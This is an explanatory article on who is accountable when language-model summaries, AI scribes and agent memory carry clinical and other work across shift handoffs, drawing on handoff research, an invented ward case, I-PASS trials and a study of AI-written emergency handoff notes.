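# Accountability when AI summaries and memory carry work across shift changes and handoffs

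## What a handoff transfers and where accountability can be lost

A handoff transfers unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from one worker to another. Nurses and doctors hand off patients when a shift ends (British hospitals say "handover"). Software engineers hand off an outage that has outlasted their turn on call, and a project team in one time zone hands its open tasks to colleagues who are just starting their day. The outgoing worker used to brief the incoming worker through a conversation, a written sheet or both. Increasingly, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, drafts the shift report, condenses the engineers' chat about the outage, or keeps the notes that the next person or AI system works from.

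If the handoff text is wrong and someone is harmed, somebody has to answer for it. That person may not be the one who had, or should have had, a chance to notice the problem, because the worker whose name is on the text may have had no real way of seeing what was missing from it.

### Three things change hands

The usual medical definition of a handoff is an exchange of information about a patient between health professionals, along with a transfer of control of the patient or responsibility for them. *Am I getting an accurate picture* (2017), a study of handovers in remote settings, repeats this definition. A handoff also brings a second person's judgment to the case, though this is easier to overlook. *Improving Handoffs in the Emergency Department* (Cheung, Kelly and colleagues, 2010) describes this fresh look as an opportunity for rescue, because the incoming doctor may catch an error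 that the outgoing doctor no longer notices.

In a handoff, the outgoing doctor compresses many hours of information into a minute or two of talk. According to Cheung and colleagues, the degree of compression depends on how complicated the case is, how well it fits a familiar pattern, how much work remains and how much time the two people have.

It can be unclear when responsibility for a patient passes from one doctor to the next, even though the handoff doesn't reduce that responsibility. An outgoing doctor often stays on to finish charts, and staff keep bringing that doctor their questions, so the incoming doctor misses events involving patients they are already responsible for. Cheung and colleagues recommend a visible signal of the transfer, such as passing over a pager or changing the name on the whiteboard, so that each patient has exactly one responsible doctor at any time.

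The chance to catch a mistake during a handoff depends on conversation. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, reviewed about 400 articles and found seven purposes that people ascribe to handoffs. Most of the literature treats a handoff as information processing, but another of the seven purposes is detecting wrong assumptions. This works because conversation exposes the outgoing worker's reasoning to someone who can question it. Cheung and colleagues accordingly regard a handoff as compromised when it runs through a third party or through recorded notes alone. They had people and recordings in mind, but a summary that a language model writes and the incoming worker reads alone is both a third party and a recorded note.

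These parts also depend on each other. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* (2016) starts from the expectation that a poor transfer of information will damage the transfer of responsibility, since a worker who never learns the reason for a decision cannot take proper charge of it. This is plausible, and the example below relies on it.

### How software comes to write the link

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. To summarise a patient's chart, the software gives the model the chart's text and an instruction, such as to write a handoff summary in under 60 words. The model generates the summary one fragment at a time, based on the chart, the instruction and the words already written. This procedure does not check which facts in the chart reached the summary. A developer can add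 that check as a separate step, but readers cannot tell from the summary's fluency whether a developer has done so.

Two kinds of error in an AI summary matter for handoffs: claims that the sources do not support, often called hallucinations, and omissions of relevant facts. A careful reader can look for unsupported claims by comparing each sentence with the chart. Finding an omission requires reading the chart itself, because the summary has no sentence to compare.

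An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft clinical note. The clinician edits the draft and gives it sign-off, a named person's confirmation that it is correct and may enter the record. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, warns of hallucinations and omissions in such notes, and warns that clinicians may, over time, fall out of the habit of writing the patient's story themselves.

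AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a code editor. In most of them, the model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its "memory" is a file or database of notes, usually written by the model, that the software saves and later adds to the model's input. When a task outgrows the space available, the software may also replace the earlier working text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. A long task can therefore include many handoffs even if only one agent works on it.

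### Three shifts and a missing condition

In this invented case, a hospital patient who takes a blood thinner twice a day falls at 14:20 and hits her head. The doctor orders a brain scan. The drug would worsen any bleeding inside the skull, so the doctor tells Ana, the day nurse, to hold the blood thinner until the scan is read. Ana types the instruction into her notes, and at 15:00 she tells Ben, the evening nurse. Nobody suspends the blood thinner order in the medication system.

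Ben withholds the 20:00 dose and marks it "not given". The patient has her scan at 21:30, but no radiologist has read it by the end of Ben's shift. At 22:45 the ward's software drafts a summary for each of his eight patients, and hers includes: "Fall at 14:20, no visible injury. Brain scan completed 21:30. Blood thinner twice daily, 20:00 dose not given." Ben signs it at 22:52.

Carla starts the night shift at 23:00. She reads that the scan is complete and that the patient has missed a dose. The medication screen shows the dose as overdue, and she gives it at 23:40. At 01:10 the radiologist reports a small bleed.

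| Who | Could see | Did or signed | Chance to catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The active drug order | Gave the instruction aloud | Good: could have suspended the order |
| Ana, day nurse | The instruction and the active order | Wrote the note and told Ben | Some: could have asked the doctor to suspend the order |
| Ben, evening nurse | Ana's note, his memory of her words, the draft summary | Withheld one dose, signed the summary | Good in principle: knew the condition and read the draft |
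| Carla, night nurse | The signed summary, the overdue dose, and Ana's note if she searched the chart | Gave the dose and signed for it | Poor: had to ask about a gap that nothing pointed to |
| Manager who chose the software | Test results, the length limit, complaints from wards | Approved the software for use | None for this patient, good for errors of this kind |
| Software company | Its own tests on many summaries | Sold the software | None for this patient, good for errors of this kind |

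Every line of the summary is true, so a check for unsupported statements would pass it. But it omits a standing instruction, a rule meant to hold until someone withdraws it, and the words "scan completed" may lead the reader to think that the waiting is over. Ben was the best placed of the three nurses to notice the omission, but when he read "dose not given", he filled in the reason from memory and the line looked complete. Carla didn't know the reason, so the line looked complete to her too. Asking aloud "why did you hold it?" would probably have prevented the patient from being given the dose.

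### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the duty to look after a piece of work from a given moment. It passed to Ben at 15:00 and to Carla at 23:00. Accountability means having to explain what happened and bear the consequences. It doesn't move at the shift change, so Ana still has to answer for what she did before 15:00. Legal liability is narrower and concerns whom the law can compel to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A hospital can be liable even if its managers made no decision about this patient.

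The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticizes discussions of computing for often reducing responsibility to liability and so neglecting answerability, the obligation to account for what one did. A similar confusion occurs in hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of hospital AI, distinguishes liability after harm, the treating clinician's duty to review AI output, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor its systems, and the vendor's duties of accuracy and openness. It found all of them under-specified in the studies it covered.

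*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) separates these strands using the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, a person or body entitled to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a sanction. An arrangement for accountability then has to specify who answers to whom, for what and under which circumstances. When the ward manager asks Carla why she gave the dose, Carla is the actor and the dose is the matter. If a court asks the hospital why it let software condense drug instructions, the hospital has to answer for its use of the software, and a good answer from Carla about the dose doesn't settle that question.

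### Many hands

Each of the six parties in the table contributed something small. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty this creates in government. He argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and how freely they acted.

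Even without software, handoffs weaken accountability on a small scale. Cheung and colleagues observe that transitions often bring a "dilution of accountability", even though a second clinician should in theory make care safer. If a faulty handoff leads to preventable harm, they expect the outgoing and incoming clinicians to share the liability. This is the judgement of experienced emergency doctors, who report no data on how often it happens.

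When software is used, a handoff also depends on people the ward staff never meet. Cooper and colleagues revisit four barriers to accountability that one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996. One is that many hands contribute to a system. A company that sells a summary tool, for example, may have built it on another company's model, which a third group trained and a fourth tested. Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a fact of nature. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has strengthened this habit, because some error is inherent in a statistical system, so any particular error can pass as inevitable. The other two are the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them, and the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues say a computer can cause harm, as a bullet can, but has no intentions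 and cannot bear blame.

Individuals can still be held responsible when many people contribute to a failure. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests describing the failure more narrowly. No single person caused "the patient's bleed to grow", but identifiable people left the order active and signed the summary. He also argues that ignorance is a limited excuse, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing the particular case. Anyone who buys summarising software should expect it to drop conditions, so the manager who bought it can also be held responsible. Thompson criticises the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 for sentences such as "information was not shared", which hide who failed to share it. Hospital incident reports can easily do the same.

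His forward-looking remedy is for an organisation to name particular people as overseers of its structure and hold them accountable for finding and repairing its defects. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved, but the overseers would have a defined job. On the ward, one named person would be accountable if the summaries kept leaving out drug instructions.

### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

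The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for responsibility, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with some machines there may be none. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that the maker never saw and the operator cannot inspect. Blaming either would then be unjust. Matthias concluded that because society is unwilling to give up such machines, it faces harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

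The argument only partly fits AI summaries, because the model behind a ward's summaries usually stays fixed between updates and does not learn from each patient. But neither its maker nor the hospital can predict which fact it will drop from which chart, so no manual can serve the purpose Matthias describes. Agents with memory fit the argument better, because their behaviour depends on notes that accumulate during use.

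The main reply is that people remain answerable because they chose to design or buy the system, or to sign its output. *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, a 2025 contribution to a debate on AI-written clinical documents, says that clinicians who review, edit and approve AI-generated text are as accountable for it as for text they wrote unaided. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, thirteen papers agreed that the clinician remains responsible, while two noted that influence over decisions was spreading to vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) also holds institutions accountable for the systems they select, configure and approve. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without advertising its dangers.

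Matthias also considered having an expert verify the machine's output. He dismissed this "trivial solution" with the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist, and added that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The first objection doesn't apply on a hospital ward where Ben is there to check the summary. The second is stronger, because to rule out omissions Ben would have to reread all eight patients' charts, which is the work the summary is meant to save him.

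So the reply names people who must answer for the harm but leaves open whether they could have prevented it. In a handoff, an accountability gap is a harm or error for which no one person both had the means to prevent it and can be made to answer for it. Ben arguably had the means, since he knew the condition. But if no dose had been due overnight, the software would have drafted a new summary at 07:00, partly from the old one, and Carla would have signed it in good faith without ever having heard of the condition. Her signature would have carried the same formal weight as Ben's, although she would have known far less.

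A fairer rule would tie accountability to what each party could do. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (2026) proposes this for the health chatbots that patients bring to their appointments. It argues that clinicians should not be accountable for the internal failures of systems they did not build, deploy, control or audit. On the ward, the same rule would hold Ben accountable for reading carefully, the hospital for giving him time to do so, and the company for disclosing what its tests had found.

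### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the blame when an automated system fails may fall on a person who had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead, and the human is the one harmed.

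One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Two days earlier, after a routine test, a worker had left valves closed that should have been open, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. Like Carla, the operators inherited a fault they could not see. They then made the accident worse by shutting off pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline.

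Her other main case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, includes a handoff from machine to people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They misread the situation, and all 228 people aboard died. Elish points out that when regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over, so any problem in the handoff can only appear as pilot error. Similarly, if a summary tool is sold on the condition that a clinician reviews every draft, any mistake that reaches a patient is, on paper, a failure of review.

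Some clinicians already see their signature this way. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from health-related Reddit forums and concluded that sign-off serves as a "legal shock absorber" for institutions that adopt AI scribes. Anonymous comments cannot show how common this view is, but *From Algorithm to Bedside* also notes that clinicians carry legal exposure that manufacturers often disclaim.

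Elish writes about public blame, mostly in American news coverage, rather than legal liability, and she does not think the pattern is inevitable. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. By the time the press covered the story, investigators had spent months on the causes, and it was clear that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Whether Carla was blamed would depend on similar evidence of what was on her screen at 23:40.

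An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds to Elish's account that the nearest worker also makes the corrections that prevent most failures, and that the AI system gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If Carla had called the radiologist before giving the dose, there would have been no incident, and the hospital would have counted that night's summary as a good one.

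## Handoffs between people: what goes wrong and what gets caught

Hospital staff were losing conditions like the one on Ana's patient during handoffs long before software wrote summaries. To judge an AI summary fairly, we need to know how much information people pass on without one and how often the incoming worker catches a mistake. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in hospitals.

### What the incoming doctor takes away

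In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed interns, doctors in their first year of hospital training, on the children's wards of the University of Chicago. They asked each outgoing intern to predict which points from the handoff the incoming intern would list as most important, and why each point mattered. Then they asked the incoming intern for the actual list. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. In 60% of cases, the most important point about the patient was not communicated, although the outgoing intern believed it was. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet they rated the quality of the handoffs highly.

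This is a strict test because an incoming intern may have heard a point but not thought it worth listing. The 60% therefore probably mixes points the intern never took in with points the intern ranked low. Either can hurt a patient at night because, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out, the night doctor covers more patients than the day staff do, has met few of them and has less senior help. The Chicago interns could look at accurate written handoffs during their interviews and still disagreed about what mattered in them.

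Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what to do if something happened 69% of the time, but plain facts only 38%. In the invented case of the patient who fell, the software's summary turned the doctor's instruction into a plain fact ("20:00 dose not given"). If the Chicago figures hold elsewhere, that change alone made the night nurse less likely to take in the point. The figures come from one specialty at one university, and the interviews covered 59% of those eligible.

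Chang and colleagues blame speakers' general habit of judging how clear they have been by what they themselves know. "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood," the psychologist Boaz Keysar, one of the team, says in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*. Ben had the same difficulty when he checked the draft summary.

### The five letters of I-PASS

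The best-tested remedy is a format called I-PASS, which the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed after a trial run at Boston Children's Hospital. Their first version used a longer mnemonic, SIGNOUT. In an interview, PSNet's *In Conversation With… Amy J. Starmer, MD, MPH* (2016), Starmer recalls that residents (doctors in specialist training) complained they could not remember what all the letters meant, and that she had trouble with them too. I-PASS has five parts, applied here to the patient who fell:

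| Part | What it covers | The patient who fell |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | Stable, unstable, or a "watcher" who might get worse | Watcher: hit her head while on a blood thinner |
| **P**atient summary | Why she is in hospital, what has happened since, the current plan | Fell at 14:20; brain scan done at 21:30, nobody has read it yet |
| **A**ction list | Tasks, each with an owner and a time | Carla to phone radiology at 23:30 if there is no report |
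| **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do then | No blood thinner until a radiologist reads the scan; if she becomes drowsy, call the doctor at once |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The incoming worker sums up, asks questions and repeats the main actions | Carla tells Ben what she is going to do overnight |

In the first four parts, the outgoing worker informs the incoming one. In the last part, the incoming worker asks questions, then summarises the key steps and restates the things to do, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

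Suppose Ben had forgotten to mention the condition. Carla would have repeated back that the scan was done, the blood thinner was overdue, and she was about to give it. Ben would have recognized that this plan was wrong, even though he hadn't noticed that the text left out a fact, because a wrong plan spoken aloud is much easier to notice than a missing sentence. Restatement can therefore catch omissions, but only while one of the two people still knows the missing fact.

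Starmer told PSNet that residents resisted this step at first but came to value it, because restating the plan often led to questions and corrections that would not otherwise have come up. When the interviewer asked whether technology could one day replace the conversation, she said it could only support it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) shows that a language model can draft text under the other headings, but nobody can restate a plan to a document and be corrected.

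### What changed in nine hospitals

Starmer's group tested the format in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first. The hospitals started in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013, and none served as a control group.

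Besides the mnemonic, the programme gave residents a two-hour workshop, a one-hour role-play session and a computer module. Senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback, and posters served as reminders. The hospitals expected a written and a spoken handoff for every patient, and seven of them built the I-PASS template into their electronic records.

Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records, orders and incident reports, and collected reports from ward nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. The counts covered 5,516 admissions before the change and 5,224 after it.

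| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer preventable injury per 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. The research nurses knew which period they were in, so they could have looked less carefully in the second. That would probably have lowered the rate of unpreventable harm too, but that rate hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

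The details are less encouraging for improving safety through better text. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that could be chance. A hospital can evidently have fuller handoffs without having fewer errors, so a high score for completeness is weak evidence that an AI summary protects patients. Medication errors, which would include the wrongly given blood thinner, made up almost half the total before the change and did not fall significantly.

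The hospitals introduced everything at once, so the results also cannot show how much of the benefit came from restating the plan. Robert Wachter, who interviewed Starmer for PSNet, suggested the fall in errors looked too large to come from better handoffs alone. Starmer thought he could be right, because the training had covered teamwork and communication in general.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the I-PASS programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and to adult as well as child patients. Observers found that the share of spoken handoffs in which doctors usually or always covered all five key elements rose from 20% before the programme to 66% afterwards. For written handoffs, the share rose from 10% to 74%. The share of spoken handoffs with a very good or excellent restatement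 by the incoming doctor rose from 31% to 83%. Residents reported 47% fewer harms from bad handoffs.

That last number may be unreliable, because the residents who reported the harms had also gone through the training. Several authors hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and separate statisticians analysed the data. The figures from before the training are useful for judging claims about summarising software. A hospital can quite easily show that its software beats doctors who have had no training in handoffs, but the same software might look mediocre beside doctors who had completed the programme.

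Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025) reviewed the evidence on structured handoffs for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Their report, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Almost all the supporting evidence comes from the people who developed it. Studies elsewhere, often with stronger designs, more often found no benefit, and neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients. The reviewers add that these studies tended to measure outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which better handoffs affect less than they affect errors, and that some may have left out parts of the training. I-PASS probably helps, but 30% is likely near the most an ordinary hospital should expect.

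### The benefit of fresh eyes

When one anaesthetist relieves another for a short break during a long operation, the incoming anaesthetist's fresh look can catch errors. Jeffrey Cooper, a safety researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues collected more than 1,000 reports of errors and equipment failures during anaesthesia. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* (Agarwala and Lane-Fall, 2017) summarises their 1982 results. Relief played a part in 96 incidents. In 28 of them, the relieving anaesthetist discovered an error or some other lapse in care, such as falling blood pressure or an empty vaporiser, the device that supplies anaesthetic gas. In 10, the relief contributed to the problem.

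The ratio of nearly three rescues to every error is unreliable because an incident was counted only if someone noticed it and connected it with the relief. That connection is easy to make when the relieving anaesthetist discovers a problem. If the outgoing anaesthetist forgot to mention something and the patient did badly two hours later, perhaps nobody made the link. Cooper's group had also seen early results from a second hospital, where changes of anaesthetist caused as many incidents as they uncovered. The group attributed the difference to how carefully each hospital transferred information and authority. Cooper later wrote that "relief that is not conducted safely is probably worse than no relief".

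A much larger study from 2016 also favours short breaks. Agarwala and Lane-Fall report that Terekhov and colleagues reviewed more than 140,000 operations at one academic hospital. The number of handoffs during an operation had no association with bad outcomes, while short breaks were associated with 6.7% fewer bad outcomes. This could be because the relieving anaesthetist notices problems the first one missed. But the rest itself could also explain it, as could staffing, since a hospital that can spare people for breaks also has people to spare in an emergency.

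In these studies, the relieving anaesthetist can see the patient, the monitors and the gas supply, and so can find the empty vaporiser even if nobody mentioned it. An incoming worker who has only a summary cannot discover an unmentioned problem this way.

### Handoffs during surgery and the harm that follows them

A large Canadian study by Philip Jones and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* seemed to show that patients do much worse after a handoff, which we wouldn't expect if handoffs catch errors. IHPI (2018), the University of Michigan's institute for health policy, reported that within 30 days, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely during surgery had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of patients who kept the same anaesthetist.

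That is a gap of 15 percentage points, but the two groups of patients were not alike. After adjusting statistically for recorded differences between them, Jones and colleagues estimated one additional bad outcome for every 15 patients handed over, or just under seven percentage points. Those differences therefore accounted for more than half of the gap. The rest could come from the handovers or from differences that nobody recorded. For example, an operation that goes badly takes longer, so it is more likely to run past the end of a shift. The trouble then leads to the handover, but the data show only that the patient had a handover and did badly.

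A randomised trial can separate the effect of a handover from the effect of a difficult or long operation. In the HandiCAP trial, published in *JAMA* in 2022, researchers in Germany randomly chose which patients would get a complete handover of anaesthesia, so difficult and long operations should have been about equally common in both groups. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, readmissions and serious complications over 30 days.

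The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the Canadian study partly measured how hard the operations were. Anaesthetists who know they are in a trial about handovers may also take more care over them than usual. Three of the four retrospective studies that Agarwala and Lane-Fall discuss linked handoffs with harm. One of the three, *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, used records from the Cleveland Clinic, where handovers followed no formal script and staff did not normally use checklists. The trial gives good grounds for thinking that a bedside handoff between two professionals need not harm the patient, but it provides little evidence about handoffs where the two never meet.

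### Facts lost between shifts

The best-known industrial case is Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from the pipework of a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night crew knew that the pump was out of service for an overhaul that had not begun. They did not know about the valve, because nobody told them at the shift change. When the other pump failed that evening, they started the one with the missing valve. The leak caused explosions and fires that killed 167 people.

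The night crew's information about the pump was true, but acting on it put them in danger because a second fact, which would have changed its meaning, was left in the paperwork for a different job.

*Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) describes a similar hospital case with a milder outcome. A 61-year-old man had a spinal drain, a thin tube that removes fluid from around the spinal cord. When an anaesthetist tried to pull it out, it only stretched. The anaesthetist and a neurosurgeon decided to try again the next day under general anaesthesia, which they hoped would relax the man's back muscles, and both wrote the plan in the chart. The next morning all five anaesthetists on duty discussed it.

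Then other operations ran late, and the case slipped into the evening. The anaesthetist on call for the night saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule. She had experience with drains and asked to take the case. The head anaesthetist said yes and nothing more. Without reading the chart, the night anaesthetist pulled on the drain while the patient was awake, and it broke. The neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left inside. The patient suffered no major consequences.

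The three words on the schedule worked as a summary that was correct but left out the one condition that mattered. A full and accurate record was available to the person who needed it, but the label gave her no reason to look. Cooper and Kamdar think the schedule did contain a clue, since doctors do not usually remove these drains in an operating room. They add that she may not have asked about it because a question with an apparently obvious answer can make a doctor look ignorant, especially in front of someone senior.

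Accountability is fairly clear in this case, though. The chart shows the plan and who wrote it. The head anaesthetist knew the plan and could have passed it on, and the on-call anaesthetist could have read it. Either could have prevented the error, and the hospital can ask each of them why they did not.

Cooper and Kamdar recommend that the incoming anaesthetist always ask, "Is there anything unusual I need to know about this patient". They also wonder whether the incoming person should go through a list and ask questions before the outgoing person reports anything, reversing the usual order. This would suit a ward with AI summaries well. The incoming nurse could read the draft first, then ask about what it does not explain, such as why a colleague held back a dose.

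Other dangerous industries have arrived at similar habits. In 2004 Emily Patterson and her colleagues published observations of shift changes at space shuttle mission control, nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. Agarwala and Lane-Fall list the strategies that several of these places shared:

- The two workers talk face to face, and the incoming one asks questions.
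- They keep interruptions to a minimum.
- They put off the transfer if something critical is under way.
- The incoming worker looks at the data before the conversation.
- The outgoing worker knows what happened on the shift before.
- Both know exactly when responsibility passes.

Patterson's team observed what careful organisations do but did not test whether each habit prevents accidents. Some of these habits have since been partly tested in hospitals. Catchpole and colleagues, who borrowed ideas from Formula 1 pit crews, had surgical teams hand over a child's equipment first and talk only afterwards, and omissions fell by 49%. Cooper and Kamdar cite a 2009 study in which doctors in training generally did not limit interruptions or read information back, although experts recommended both.

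Most of these habits need two people in conversation. A summary that the incoming worker reads alone can help with at most one of the habits, looking at the data beforehand.

### What a second check is worth

A short calculation shows what is at stake when the conversation disappears. Let *e* be the fraction of items in a handoff that are wrong or missing. The outgoing worker checks the handoff and catches a fraction *d*₁ of the errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*₁). The incoming worker then catches a fraction *d*₂ of what is left. The fraction of items that are still wrong after both checks is

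*e*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂).

This holds only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the incoming worker is as likely to catch an error the outgoing worker missed as any other error. Two people who read the same text with the same assumptions will tend to miss the same errors.

In an invented example, 100 errors go through two independent checks that each catch 60%. The first check leaves 40 errors and the second leaves 16. If the incoming worker does the second check with only the summary, and no patient, chart or colleague to compare it with, they might catch just 10% of the remaining errors. That leaves 36 errors instead of 16, even though two people have still checked the text and both may have signed it.

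The handoff can also create errors, as Cooper's incidents showed. If it adds 10 new ones, an incoming worker who catches 24 old errors more than makes up for them, but with one who catches only 4, the patient would have been safer if the first worker had stayed. This may partly explain why relief looked helpful at one of Cooper's hospitals and made no difference on balance at the other.

An AI summary could still leave fewer errors in the end by starting with fewer, since software can include items that a tired nurse forgets. But if the incoming worker's check drops from catching 60% of errors to catching 10%, the software has to cut the original 100 errors to 44 to match the 16 that survived before. The outgoing worker's check may weaken too, because reading a draft takes less thought than writing one. If that check also fell from 60% to 40%, the summary could start with no more than about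 30 errors without leaving patients worse off than they were with two people talking.

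## AI-written notes from the emergency department to the ward

When an emergency doctor admits a patient, a ward doctor from another department takes over, usually without having met the patient. The diagnosis is often still uncertain, and the emergency doctor has other patients waiting. Several research groups have tested whether a language model can write the note that goes with the patient. Their results give some idea of how many errors these notes contain before either doctor checks them.

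In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the first detailed safety test of AI-written handoff notes, which they ran at an 840-bed teaching hospital in New York. They could compare the software's notes with doctors' notes because the hospital had made a written handoff note compulsory for emergency department admissions in April 2023. However, informal reviews three and six months after that change found that the doctors' notes varied in completeness and quality.

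Most hospitals would have had no doctor-written handoff notes to compare with the AI's. Vince Hartman told Freeman, who reported on the study, that American emergency doctors generally hand over by telephone or in person and often write no handoff note. In those hospitals, an AI note might replace a conversation in which the ward doctor can ask questions. The New York study compared only written notes, so we can't tell from it whether that change would be worthwhile.

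### How the software wrote a note

In the New York system, fixed rules copied test results, vital signs, medications, requests for specialist advice and scan conclusions from the patient's record. A language model wrote the narrative, which covered the history of the illness, the diagnoses under consideration, the immediate plan, what had happened in the emergency department and where the patient was going next. This division makes sense because copying values such as potassium levels by rule keeps the model from inventing them.

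The language model was Meta's Llama-2 7B, which is small and long outdated. The hospital required all data to stay on its own computers, which limited the choice. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so the software first had to shorten the record. It ranked the notes by type and time of writing and removed duplicate sentences. A second model, RoBERTa, then estimated how likely each sentence was to contribute to a handoff note, and the software used those estimates to choose the text for Llama-2. This process could remove a fact before Llama-2 began writing, and no instruction to Llama-2 could restore it.

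Hartman and colleagues randomly selected 1,600 patient visits from April to September 2023 that had ended in admission. They used 1,500 to train the model to imitate doctors' handoff notes and kept 100 for testing. Many of the notes were too uneven to train on, so Hartman and three senior emergency physicians first spent about 200 hours correcting and annotating them.

### What the three physicians found

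The same three physicians then scored 50 of the test cases. For each, they reviewed the emergency record and rated both the treating doctor's note and the AI note from 1 to 5. They rated usefulness on the assumption that a doctor would edit the note before sending it, but rated safety for the worst case, in which the AI note replaced the doctor's and nobody checked it.

| Average score out of 5 | AI note | Doctor's note |
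|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The doctors' notes did better on every measure, though most of the AI notes' scores were 4 or 5 and no rater thought any error was life-threatening. Hartman is chief executive and co-founder of Abstractive Health, which develops summarising software for hospitals. The three raters are co-authors who had helped prepare the training notes, and the published methods do not describe hiding from them which notes were AI-written. These ties would more likely help the software than hurt it, so the finding that the doctors' notes were better is fairly believable.

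Automatic scoring gave the opposite result. ROUGE-2, a standard measure, counts the two-word sequences a note shares with a reference note. The AI notes scored 0.322 and the doctors' notes 0.088. But the reference notes were the team's corrected versions, and the model had trained on 1,500 notes corrected in the same way. The doctors wrote theirs on shift, without knowing that anyone would compare them with that style.

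Another measure, SCALE, estimates how well the source notes support the text. The AI notes scored 0.691 and the doctors' notes 0.456. Hartman and colleagues explain that doctors write tersely, with jargon and shortcuts that lower the score, and often add things they know from outside the source notes. If a doctor writes "daughter says he is not himself today" and nobody put that in the chart, SCALE counts the line as unsupported, even though it may be the most useful one in the note.

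A hospital that relied on these automatic scores would have concluded that the software wrote better notes than its doctors. Many researchers also rely on them. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of 46 papers on language software in emergency departments, found that only 11 added any human judgement to the scores.

### Missing facts and faulty logic

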